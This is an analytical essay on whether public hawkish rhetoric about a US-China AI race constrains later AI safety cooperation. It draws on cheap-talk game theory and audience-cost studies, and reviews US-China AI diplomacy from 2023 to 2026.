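# How public hawkish rhetoric constrains later international AI safety cooperation

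## The argument, and what Washington and Beijing have said about AI

Hawkish rhetoric is public speech that presents a rival as a threat and favours confrontation or superiority over agreement. In the United States, officials, company heads and commentators often describe artificial intelligence (AI) development as a race with China and a Chinese victory as a disaster. Chinese officials accuse Washington of holding their country back, and tell their own party that China must gain the advantage. Over the same years, the two governments have met on and off to discuss making AI safer. Some people who want more of those meetings think that hawkish rhetoric now makes it harder for the two governments to reach an agreement later.

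Xiao (2026) makes a diplomatic version of the argument in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao Qian is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xiao writes that experts from both countries already discuss many of the technical questions in unofficial meetings, so the main obstacles are political. Xiao therefore asks both governments to tone down accounts that treat every AI development as a move in a rivalry, and to avoid new sanctions just before talks.

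For the rhetoric to do this kind of damage, four things have to be true:

1. **Giving up a public hawkish position is costly.** A leader who has promised to beat China loses support or credibility by signing something with China.
2. **The cost reaches those who decide.** Annoyed columnists are not enough. Whoever has to approve the agreement must feel the loss, or expect to.
3. **The rival takes the words as evidence of intent.** Officials in Beijing hear "win the race" and conclude that Washington would use any agreement to get ahead, or officials in Washington draw the same conclusion about Beijing.
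4. **The effect lasts until the two governments want to cooperate.** A statement that everyone has forgotten by the time of the negotiation constrains nobody.

The domestic and foreign parts of this argument can fail separately. Voters might forgive any reversal, but the rival could still stop believing friendly offers. Or the rival might ignore speeches while supporters at home keep the leader from changing course. Either effect would constrain later cooperation only if it lasted.

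There is a good case that hawkish rhetoric does little to constrain later cooperation. Governments sign agreements when they expect to gain from them and can tell whether the other party is complying. They judge a rival by its actions, such as which chips it sells and which firms it sanctions, and they discount speeches because they know politicians write them for a home audience. Politicians can also reinterpret a slogan about winning the AI race as a reason for talks. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, did this in May 2026, while Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were meeting in Beijing. Lawder reported for Reuters that Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead in AI, gave that lead as the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails, and doubted that there would be any talks if China were ahead. On that account, winning the race makes agreement possible.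 Bessent is not a neutral witness to Beijing's motives, and his explanation is convenient for an American official. Still, a politician can evidently take a hawkish position and pursue talks if he wants them.

Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, made a similarly hard-headed case for talking to China in July 2026. She argued that dialogue lets Washington see where China is going and where it is vulnerable, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

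Even Xiao's examples of rising mistrust are mostly actions rather than words. The US government restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters. A Chinese vulnerability database announced what it called a backdoor in Claude, the AI model of the US company Anthropic, and the Chinese firm Alibaba then banned Claude internally. The example closest to pure rhetoric is Bessent's talk of sanctions against Chinese AI companies, to which China's commerce ministry responded with an accusation of "AI hegemonism". The claim is hard to test because harsh words and harsh actions tend to occur together, and a government that cooperates less after both may be reacting only to the actions.

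### Kinds of statement and kinds of speaker

A specific pledge or threat names something the speaker will do or prevent, so critics can ask whether a later agreement breaks it. In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that his government would "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities" (Bloomberg Government, *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI*). He also promised to "block such efforts full stop", referring to hostile states that turn AI into a weapon (transcript in Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

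A general posture is vaguer. The standard example is the opening line of the White House's July 2025 *America's AI Action Plan*: "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". It is hard to say what would contradict that, because an administration could present almost any agreement as part of winning, as Bessent did.

Describing a rival's character does not commit the speaker to any action. In the Paris speech, Vance warned that partnering with authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", but he did not mention China by name (Garver, 2025, *Vance stakes claim to US leadership in AI*). Language that sets one's own country against tyranny may still harm the idea of agreement more than a broken pledge would, because it gives people a reason to distrust anything the rival signs.

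It also matters who is speaking, whether an official, a company head or a commentator. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects several examples of the American race story, including President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In another, from August 2026, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The commentator Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that companies would soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He also wrote, "The torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first." *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024) quotes that line in arguing for cooperation instead.

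Zuckerberg and Aschenbrenner don't set national policy or sign international agreements, so their words matter mainly if officials adopt them or if readers in Beijing mistake them for Washington's view. The idea of an AI race did reach official bodies. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

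### What the two governments could agree on

The least demanding form of cooperation is incident notification, where each government tells the other when an AI system has done something dangerous or unexpected. Xiao wants this because a technical failure can look like an attack. An AI system might issue a false warning or take some unintended action in a foreign network, and the affected government would have little time to judge whether it was deliberate. Xiao proposes starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

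Limits on dangerous uses would go further. Both governments might promise not to use AI for certain decisions or against certain targets. Xiao suggests voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities and agreed categories of protected infrastructure. Limits can also cover third parties. Lawder reported that the two delegations in Beijing in May 2026 were discussing a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models.

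Shared testing methods would give experts an agreed way to find out whether a model is dangerous before a company releases it. Xiao envisions a joint technical working group that meets regularly and compares how each country evaluates models and classifies risks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents both came up in the autumn 2026 talks.

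A verified slowdown would require the most from each government, which would have to hold back its most advanced developers and have some way of checking that the other was doing the same. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put a slowdown on the public agenda with an essay in September 2026. The case for one rests on the dangers that Rendall and colleagues see in a race: a rival may overtake you, the competition may set off a war, and humans may lose control of systems far more intelligent than they are. Checking would be hard because, according to the same paper, AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and current measurements of what it can do are imprecise.

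If hawkish rhetoric constrains cooperation, it should constrain these four kinds of cooperation to very different degrees. An emergency hotline is compatible with nearly any slogan about winning. Shared testing is more awkward for a government that has promised to keep AI capabilities from its adversaries, because knowing how to test a model can overlap with knowing how to improve it. A slowdown directly contradicts "win the race." Evidence that hawkish governments can set up a hotline is therefore weak evidence about whether they could agree to slow down.

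### Official words and official talks, 2023 to May 2026

The record starts in November 2023, a fairly hopeful month. On 1 November, Brakel recounts, American and Chinese representatives shared a stage at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Two weeks later Joe Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), they affirmed the need to "improve AI safety through U.S.-China government talks", and Biden stressed that the two countries were in competition. Xinhua, the official Chinese news agency, announced the same agreement in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found the Chinese statement on the summit vaguer than the American one, with AI listed beside matters such as counter-narcotics. CNN (2023) relayed Chinese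 state media reports that Xi had also called on the United States to "not scheme to suppress or contain China".

The promised talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House, State Department and Commerce Department officials met a Chinese delegation that included the foreign and science ministries, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Both governments then published accounts with much the same structure, combining praise for the exchange, a statement of principles and a complaint. Watson (2024), in *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*, called the discussion "candid and constructive", affirmed the need for open lines of communication on AI risk, and recorded US concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, in *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue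 on AI* (2024), also described the exchange as constructive. It reported that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance and had made clear its "solemn position on the U.S. restrictions and repression".

So each government was willing to meet in Geneva while the other was still complaining. But no second round followed for more than two years. The change of tone in Washington under Trump doesn't fully explain the gap, because Biden remained president for eight months after Geneva and no second round took place then either.

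In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi also affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) mentions that each country had co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, Camp and Bachman (2025) judged the results of the whole process "modest" overall and the nuclear statement its most significant advance. That seems right, since the statement limits a dangerous use of AI but the leaders announced no way of checking that it is kept.

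Trump returned to office in January 2025 and rescinded Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day. In his Paris speech on 11 February, Vance not only warned about authoritarian regimes but also dismissed AI safety, the subject on which the two countries had been talking: "The AI future is not going to be won by handwringing about safety." Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who was at the same summit, offered to work with other countries and share China's discoveries, Garver reported. The day before the speech, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson had said that China took AI safety seriously, and had objected to "drawing lines along ideological difference" and to politicising technology.

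The Chinese government was also talking about winning. On 25 April 2025 Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. In their summary of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), the translators say Xi stressed the importance of China "achieving superiority in AI" and the need for better domestic chips. The newsletter Sinocism translates one passage as being about how to "seize the initiative and gain the advantage in the AI field". Xi also raised AI risks in the session and called for new laws and monitoring. Vance had spoken of adversaries to a hall full of foreign governments, whereas Xi was addressing party leaders in a meeting that state media then publicised.

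The United States and China released AI plans within a week of each other in July 2025. The American plan, released on 23 July, combined the language of dominance with a more specific commitment to "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", which bears directly on where the two countries might cooperate. It also listed work on controlling AI systems and evaluating their national security risks. Three days later, in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang presented China's plan for global AI governance and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, in terms that China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) rendered as "open, inclusive and equitable". Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies (Sobhan, 2025, *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*).

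Some American readers doubted Li's offer. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, Graham Brookie interpreted the collaborative language as cover for an effort to replace the existing international order with one centred on state control. Mark Scott, in the same collection, saw overlapping interests that might allow common technical standards. This disagreement bears on the premise about intent, because if conciliatory words persuade so few people in the rival's capital, hawkish words may be no better as evidence. But people may believe a rival's threats more readily than its offers, in which case conciliatory language can't repair the damage from hawkish language.

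By December Trump was signalling that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to China. That was in tension with a plan that had promised stronger enforcement of chip export controls, and with Vance's pledge in Paris. The announcement shocked many people, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS. By May 2026 reportedly no H200s had reached China, and the obstacle by then was the Chinese Communist Party's own limits on buying them.

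Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, and both governments now spoke more warmly about the relationship as a whole. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) traced to Xi. But the fact sheet did not mention AI. On 19 May, a Chinese spokesperson announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Washington had still issued no matching statement when CSIS published its analysis.

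I doubt the constraint at issue explains much of that silence. Having promised dominance, the administration could have been reluctant to put its name on a safety dialogue with its rival, but American officials spoke about the subject publicly. Trump mentioned shared AI safety standards to reporters on the flight home, and Bessent discussed guardrails on television, promising to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and then "roll those out to the world".

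The timing fits the opposing view better. Ten months separated the Action Plan from the Beijing summit, and nobody in Washington had withdrawn the language of dominance, but the technology had changed. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks, and worry about AI risks rose in both capitals, as Chow reported. Both governments had a new reason to talk, and they agreed to talk. They had not yet agreed to anything that would weaken either one's position in the race, and as late as July they had announced few details about what the talks would cover.

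## What costless statements can reveal

Scott Bessent said Beijing wanted to talk because America led in AI. He gave up nothing by saying so and committed himself to nothing, and Chinese officials had no way to check the claim. Economists call such statements cheap talk, and most public talk of winning the AI race is cheap talk too. A rival can sometimes learn from it, even though a government with any intention could say the same words. Economists have worked out when this is possible, and their conditions give some idea of what Beijing could learn from an American speech, or Washington from a Chinese one.

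### Why only vague messages survive

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. A speaker who knows a fact that a listener does not sends a message, and the listener then acts. Both care about the action but not about the message itself. In a military example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the speaker knows how severe a conflict is and the listener decides how much to spend on it.

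For an AI version, suppose an American official knows how advanced a Chinese AI programme is, and Congress decides how much to spend in response. Both want to spend more if the programme is more advanced. But the official is a hawk who always wants to spend a bit more than Congress would if it knew the facts. Call that extra amount b.

If Congress believed precise reports, the official would add b to the truth every time. Congress would work this out and subtract b, and then the official would have to add more. So Congress can't take any precise figure at face value.

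Vague messages can survive, though. Say the official can only choose between "minor" and "serious". If the programme is primitive, "serious" would lead Congress to spend far more than even a hawk wants, so the official does better with "minor", which is also true. Small exaggerations pay and large ones don't, so honest communication needs messages far enough apart that every available exaggeration is a large one. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under fairly general assumptions, the speaker in effect reports only which of several intervals the fact lies in. (Their proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected without having to change the theorem.)

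*Communication games between managers and market* (Jiang, 2025) works through a simple case. The fact, m, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The listener chooses an action, y, and loses (y − m)², so the listener's ideal action is m. The speaker loses (y − (m + b))² and would therefore prefer m + b. A listener who knows only that m lies in some interval does best to choose the midpoint.

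A speaker whose fact falls exactly on the cut-point between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages. Otherwise speakers just to one side of the cut-point would switch. If a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on are the end points of the intervals, this condition simplifies to:

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b

In other words, each interval is wider than the one below it by 4b.

If b = 0.05, each interval is 0.2 wider than the last. Three intervals fit between 0 and 1 if the lowest is about 0.133 wide, which puts the cut-points at about 0.133 and 0.467. Four can't fit, because even if the lowest shrank to nothing, the other three would span 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. So this speaker has at most three meaningful messages, such as "low", "medium" and "high".

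The condition holds at the lower cut-point. A speaker who knows that m is 0.133 would like an action of 0.183. Saying "low" leads to an action of 0.067, the midpoint of the bottom interval, and saying "medium" leads to 0.300. Both miss the speaker's ideal by about 0.117.

By Jiang's formula, three vague messages reduce the listener's expected loss from 0.083 with no information to about 0.016. But the number of possible messages drops quickly as b rises. Once b reaches 0.25, even two messages are impossible and the listener learns nothing, although both players still agree that a higher m calls for a higher y. This hurts the speaker too, because in Jiang's case both players do better on average when the listener learns more. The hawkish official would therefore like Congress to trust these reports, but can't bring that about by talking.

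These are upper limits on what the listener learns. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, points out that cheap talk can always fail completely, even between people who want exactly the same thing. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker has no reason to choose messages carefully, and then the listener is right to ignore them. If Chinese officials had stopped listening to American speeches about AI, they would have no reason under this theory to start again.

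People seem to convey a little more information than the theory predicts. In the laboratory experiments of *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009), speakers conveyed less as their interests diverged from the listener's, as Crawford and Sobel predicted, but their messages were consistently more informative than the model allows.

### When every politician says it

In the worked case, what the speaker wants the listener to do depends on the facts. Sobel shows that cheap talk conveys nothing when the speaker wants the same action whatever the facts are. For example, every job applicant wants a higher wage, so if some costless claim led employers to pay more, every applicant would make it, and employers would learn nothing from it. Economists call it pooling when speakers with different private information all send the same message.

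"Beating China" looks a lot like that claim. Suppose some American politicians would sign an AI safety agreement and others never would, but voters reward both groups for promising to beat China. Both groups then make the promise, so Beijing can't use it to tell them apart. *Strategic Symbolic Politics* (Foster 2020) defines symbolic politics as public actions that are "both costless and inherently inconsequential" and that purport to support some group, and it includes campaign statements among its examples.

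Chinese appeals for cooperation have the same weakness. The wording of Li Qiang's proposal in Shanghai for a world AI organisation could not show whether China sincerely wanted shared rules, because a government with the aims that Graham Brookie suspected would have proposed the same thing.

Pooling breaks down if some speakers gain less from the phrase than others. Politicians who wanted an agreement might avoid the slogan if they thought it would wreck their chances of getting one, and Beijing could then learn something about a speaker's intentions from hearing it. This is more likely with specific pledges than with general postures. Someone who planned to sell advanced chips to China had a reason not to make Vance's pledge in Paris. But Vance made it, and Trump moved towards allowing H200 sales anyway. The administration may have changed its mind. Or it may have wanted the applause regardless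 of its plans, in which case even this fairly specific pledge was weak evidence of intent.

### A hawk who asks for restraint

In the worked case, the hawkish official says "high" for any value from 0.467 to 1, more than half the range, but says "low" only for values below 0.133. Congress therefore learns far more from this official's reassurance than from their alarm. The pattern reverses for a dove who always wants to spend less than Congress would. A dove's warnings are more precise than their reassurances.

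Jiang summarises a similar case, Morgan and Stocken's model of stock analysts, in which investors don't know whether an analyst shares their interests or wants to talk up the share price. Analysts in this model can credibly convey bad news but not good news. By the same reasoning, a hawk who plays down a threat or a dove who warns of one should influence listeners more than someone who says what people expect.

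How much a costless statement reveals depends on who is listening. An American hawk who tells Congress that fears of Chinese AI are overblown is arguing against the hawk's own bias. If the same hawk tells Beijing that both countries should show restraint, the statement may serve that bias, because a hawk who secretly meant to race ahead would also want China to slow down. Sobel mentions Robert Aumann's argument that, in a game where one outcome was better for both players than the other, no costless promise made beforehand would be credible. A slowdown in AI has the same problem if each government wants the other to slow down regardless of what it plans to do itself.

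Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, give a test for such unexpected statements. The listener has good reason to believe one if the speaker would want it believed when it is true but not when it is false. A hawk's appeal to Beijing for restraint passes only if an insincere hawk would lose something, most likely at home, by making it.

### One speech heard in Congress and in Beijing

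Farrell and Gibbons studied the simplest case of a statement made to two audiences. A speaker knows which of two things is true. Two listeners each choose between two actions, and each wants the one that fits the truth. The speaker gains or loses from each listener's choice, and the speaker's overall result is the sum of the two. In private, a listener can believe the speaker only if the speaker prefers that listener to know the truth, whichever thing is true. In public, a lie misleads both listeners, so the speaker weighs the total gains against the total losses.

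Suppose an American administration is either willing or unwilling to sign an AI safety agreement, and nobody else knows which. If Beijing thinks the administration is willing, it will prepare for talks, and if not, for a contest. Congress will likewise prepare either to consider an agreement or to fund more competition. The illustrative numbers below show how much better off the administration is when a listener believes the truth rather than the opposite, so a negative number means the administration has a reason to lie.

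| Situation | Beijing: willing / unwilling | Congress: willing / unwilling | Total: willing / unwilling | Where honesty is credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild penalty in Congress | +2 / −1 | −1 / +3 | +1 / +2 | In public only |
| Harsh penalty in Congress | +2 / −1 | −4 / +3 | −2 / +2 | Nowhere |
| Harsh penalty, no wish to fool Beijing | +2 / +1 | −4 / +3 | −2 / +4 | In private with Beijing |

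In the mild case, an unwilling administration would like to fool Beijing into relaxing, and a willing one would like Congress to think it tough, so neither listener can trust what an administration says in private. But an unwilling administration that publicly pretended to be willing would gain 1 in Beijing and lose 3 in Congress. Beijing can believe a public offer because Congress also hears it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and suggest that it may operate when a politician addresses liberal and conservative voters together.

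If Congress punishes apparent softness more severely, a willing administration also talks tough, and Beijing can't distinguish it from an unwilling one by what it says. In the last case, the penalty is still harsh, but an unwilling administration would prefer that Beijing knew its position, perhaps to avoid a miscalculation. The administration can then speak honestly in private, but not in public, because Congress is also listening. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. One of their examples is a summit, where they write that making all negotiating statements public might leave "only vacuous posturing".

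Hawkish rhetoric could therefore do damage even if each hawkish statement is uninformative. If years of talk about beating China raise the penalty for seeming open to a deal, administrations that want an agreement will stop saying so in public, and Beijing will lose a source of evidence about them. That penalty is a form of audience cost, the support a leader loses for abandoning a public position, and its size is an input to the model.

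Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found some support for the general idea in a laboratory experiment. They found clear evidence that adding another audience changes communication between the speaker and the original listener. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a speaker who can be honest with each listener in private can always be honest with both in public. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed for three kinds of speaker instead of two and found cases where this isn't true. There are more than two possible positions on AI cooperation, so public speeches may be a worse source of information than Farrell and Gibbons's model implies.

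### Honesty as an asset

So far each speaker has spoken once, but governments deal with each other for decades. Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2003) builds a theory of diplomacy on these repeated dealings. How much each government cares about the issue varies from dispute to dispute. A government caught bluffing has more trouble getting others to believe it in the near future. Credibility is valuable because it lets a government get its way on the issues it cares about most without fighting, so a government often benefits from admitting that an issue isn't worth a fight.

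Trager's (2016) review of this literature, *The Diplomacy of War and Peace*, points out that governments in Sartori's model still bluff when an issue is worth the risk of exposure but not worth a war. They also fight over a wider range of issues when they have a good reputation to protect, which makes war more likely overall in much of the model. The review adds that communication depends on shared expectations about how a government regains its credibility. If it could do so only by carrying out a threat, honest signalling would collapse.

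Sartori's mechanism can work on AI statements only if other governments can detect lies. Nobody can show that a promise of "global dominance" was a lie, but Chinese officials can compare a pledge to deny China advanced chips with what Washington later allows Nvidia to sell. After the H200 decision, they had grounds to discount the next such pledge. Reports of AI incidents would suit the mechanism better, since the two governments would exchange them repeatedly and could sometimes establish afterwards whether one was true. They would also answer some yes-or-no questions, such as whether an attack came from a malfunctioning system. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Cheap Talk* that complete honesty is possible when there are only a few distinct facts to report and the speaker's bias is small, because the speaker can't distort the truth only slightly.

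It is less clear whose reputation is at stake. Trager observes that many international relations scholars attach reputations to states, while diplomats and those who study their work often attach them to individuals. If reputations belong to individuals, any trust that Biden's delegation earned in Geneva in May 2024 did not pass to the officials who replaced its members.

### The risk of a breach

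*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) starts from the observation that states often change course when they come to see another state as hostile. They arm, look for allies, or even strike first. A threat may therefore damage the whole relationship, including parts that the threatening government would like to keep. If the government makes the threat anyway, its rival can infer that it cares a lot about the issue. A costless statement can thus be informative because of the reaction it risks, even if nobody remembers past lies.

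The 2016 review describes when this mechanism fails. An aggressive government does better to hide its plans if the rival is very likely to refuse and prepare for war. If the rival is very likely to give in, all governments make threats, even those that would never carry them out.

This could apply to official statements about AI. An administration that wants Chinese help against criminal misuse of powerful models risks losing that help when it threatens Chinese AI companies with sanctions, so Beijing can infer something about the administration's priorities from the threat. This wouldn't apply to statements by a commentator or company head with no stake in the relationship, or by an official who expects Beijing to react the same way whatever anyone says.

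Governments can also learn from how a rival ranks its aims. Trager has argued that a diplomat who concedes that some issues aren't worth a fight can be more convincing about the ones that are. In Wolitzky's example, a seller with two products can't credibly say that both are excellent, but can credibly say which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Beijing might similarly believe that Washington wants incident notification more than shared testing, while doubting a general claim to want cooperation. But the seller doesn't care which product the customer buys, whereas a government that expected an advantage from one of the measures would have a reason to lie about its ranking.

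Trager studied documents written by British foreign policy elites between the Crimean War and the First World War, and found that about half of the inferences they recorded came from diplomatic encounters. This is evidence against the view that governments learn only from costly actions. It is weaker evidence that public speeches are informative, because a diplomat in a meeting can ask questions and tailor a message to one listener.

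### Listeners who misjudge the speaker

The basic models also assume that the listener knows the speaker's incentives. In the worked case, Congress knows that b is 0.05. An analyst in Beijing who reads an American speech has to guess how much the speaker gains from it at home, how much the speaker cares about China's reaction, and whether the speaker has any influence. An analyst who underestimates the domestic reward will mistake a common slogan for evidence of real hostility, while one who overestimates it will mistake a genuine threat for campaigning. Theorists can model this uncertainty, as Morgan and Stocken did with stock analysts, but the investors in their model know the odds that a stock analyst is biased. Nobody in Beijing or Washington has reliable odds for the other capital's politicians.

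Pooling gives a rival little reason to infer anything from "win the race" only if the rival understands why politicians say it. Chinese officials who don't follow American elections closely might take the phrase literally. American officials might do the same with a translated line from a Politburo study session if they don't know what party leaders routinely say at such sessions.

The models also assume that the speaker already knows the truth. In early 2025 the Trump administration may not have decided how it would treat a safety agreement with China, and a speech can't reveal an intention that nobody has formed, though it can help to form one. Trager's review recounts Robert Jervis's point that if one state professes hostility towards another, the other's reaction may give the first state reasons to take hostile actions it had never planned. Beijing might learn nothing about Washington's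 plans from a slogan but prepare for the worst anyway, giving Washington a reason to act on the slogan.

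## The cost of backing down from a public position

A public statement that was easy to make can be politically damaging to take back. If an American president promises never to make a deal with China on AI and then makes one, opponents can use the broken promise against the president. Political scientists have mostly studied this risk as an advantage, because a leader who would suffer politically for retreating can make threats that a rival believes. But the same risk can stop two leaders from signing an agreement that would benefit both their countries.

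### How a leader gains from having no way out

The economist Thomas Schelling described the advantage of being unable to back down in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). If a house buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party not to pay more than a certain price, paying more would mean losing the bet, so the seller has to accept that price or lose the sale. Schelling's better-known example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Political scientists call this tying one's hands.

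Public opinion can serve the same purpose as the bet. Schelling thought that governments sometimes make public statements before a negotiation to stir up opinion at home that rules out concessions. He also saw the risk that a government might commit itself to a position the other side can't accept, causing the talks to break down.

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, a 1994 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, models the cost of backing down in an international crisis. Two leaders are in a dispute, and at any moment either can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down loses whatever is in dispute, and that loss is the same whenever it happens. The leader also incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation continues.

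For example, suppose a leader counts losing the disputed territory as a loss of 5 and a war as a loss of 10. At first, the leader would rather concede than fight, so any threat of war is a bluff. If weeks of public threats add an audience cost of 7, conceding becomes a loss of 12. The leader would now rather fight, so the threat is no longer a bluff.

Early in a crisis, a leader who takes a public position that would be damaging to abandon shows a rival that the issue matters to them, since a leader who expected to retreat would keep quiet. If the rival later sees that the leader no longer has a reason to retreat, it concedes. But if both leaders pass that point before either realises it, they go to war over something that neither would have fought for at the start. Fearon expected democracies to do well in such contests, because voters can remove a leader who backs down.

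### When both leaders have tied their hands

The bargaining range is the set of agreements that both sides prefer to having no agreement. Suppose an AI safety agreement would bring the American and Chinese leaders a joint gain of 20, which they can divide by adjusting the terms. Both have publicly opposed such a deal, so signing costs the American leader a and the Chinese leader b. If the American leader's share of the gain is x, the Chinese leader gets 20 − x. The American leader will sign only if x is at least a, and the Chinese leader only if 20 − x is at least b. Some value of x satisfies both conditions only if:

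a + b ≤ 20

| Cost to American leader (a) | Cost to Chinese leader (b) | American shares that both would accept | Gain left after both costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 to 16 | 12 |
| 12 | 3 | 12 to 17 | 5 |
| 12 | 12 | None | −4 |

If backing down would cost each leader 12, each needs at least 12 from an agreement, but there is only 20 to share. They don't sign, although they could have had 10 each without their earlier speeches.

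This gives neither leader any bargaining power. Schelling's house buyer loses his bet only if he pays too much, so the seller can prevent that by lowering the price. But a leader who has opposed any deal with the rival suffers a loss at home for signing one, whatever its terms. In the third row, the American leader must get at least 12 of the 20 just to make up for that loss. If the two leaders split the remaining 5 equally, each is 2.5 better off instead of 10. A politician who takes such a position must gain something else from it, most likely approval at the time.

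A narrower pledge, such as refusing to sign an agreement without inspections, is more like the buyer's bet. It might win better terms, and it prevents agreement only if the rival can't accept inspections.

The example optimistically assumes that the leaders can shift gains between them. If preventing accidents is worth 10 to each leader and neither can compensate the other, a deal is possible only if each leader's own cost is 10 or less. Costs of 12 and 3 would then rule out a deal, even though their total of 15 is less than the combined gain of 20. The leaders may also gain much less than their countries do. A president gets little credit for averting an accident, because nobody sees what would have happened.

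The benefits of an agreement matter as much as the political damage from backing down. A verified slowdown would hurt both leaders more at home than an emergency hotline would, but it could also benefit them far more.

### What people tell researchers about broken threats

No one knows what a and b are for an AI agreement. The best-known way to estimate such costs is to describe a broken commitment to members of the public and ask what they think of the leader. Tomz (2007) used this method in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* to produce the first direct evidence that audience costs exist. Tomz described a country that invades its neighbour. In one version, the US president says the United States will stay out, and it does. In another, the president threatens to send troops and then doesn't. The United States stays out in both versions, so a difference in approval reflects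 the empty threat.

The empty threat lowered the president's approval by 16 percentage points, and the drop was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down. The drop was especially clear among politically active people, who are the most likely to influence government decisions.

The reason most people gave Tomz for disapproving was that the president had said one thing and done another. If they really dislike inconsistency, they should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. Levy, McKoy and colleagues, in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, tested this in the summer of 2014 with 2,226 Americans recruited online. They used Tomz's invasion story but varied both what the president said and what the president did:

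| What the president said | What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| The US will stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| The US will send troops if the attack continues | Stayed out ("backing out") | 29% |
| The US will send troops if the attack continues | Sent troops | 53% |
| The US will stay out | Sent troops ("backing in") | 41% |

Approval of how the president handled the situation was 22 points lower when the president backed out and 12 points lower when the president backed in, although presidents who cited new information did much better in both cases. Overall approval would presumably move much less.

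The penalty for backing in may not be reliable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment, run in July and August 2021. Respondents again punished a president who backed out, but they supported one who backed in no less than one who had been consistent. The public may have changed since 2014, or the original result may have been a fluke.

It isn't clear whether signing an AI agreement would be more like backing in or backing out. A president who signs one after ruling out working with China has broken a promise not to act, as in backing in, but has also moved from a tough position to a softer one, as in backing out. If people punish broken promises as such, both comparisons suggest they would punish the president for signing. The 2021 results suggest a different explanation, perhaps that people punish leaders who promise to stand up to an aggressor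 and then fail to. In that case, voters would punish the president only if they saw the agreement as that kind of failure.

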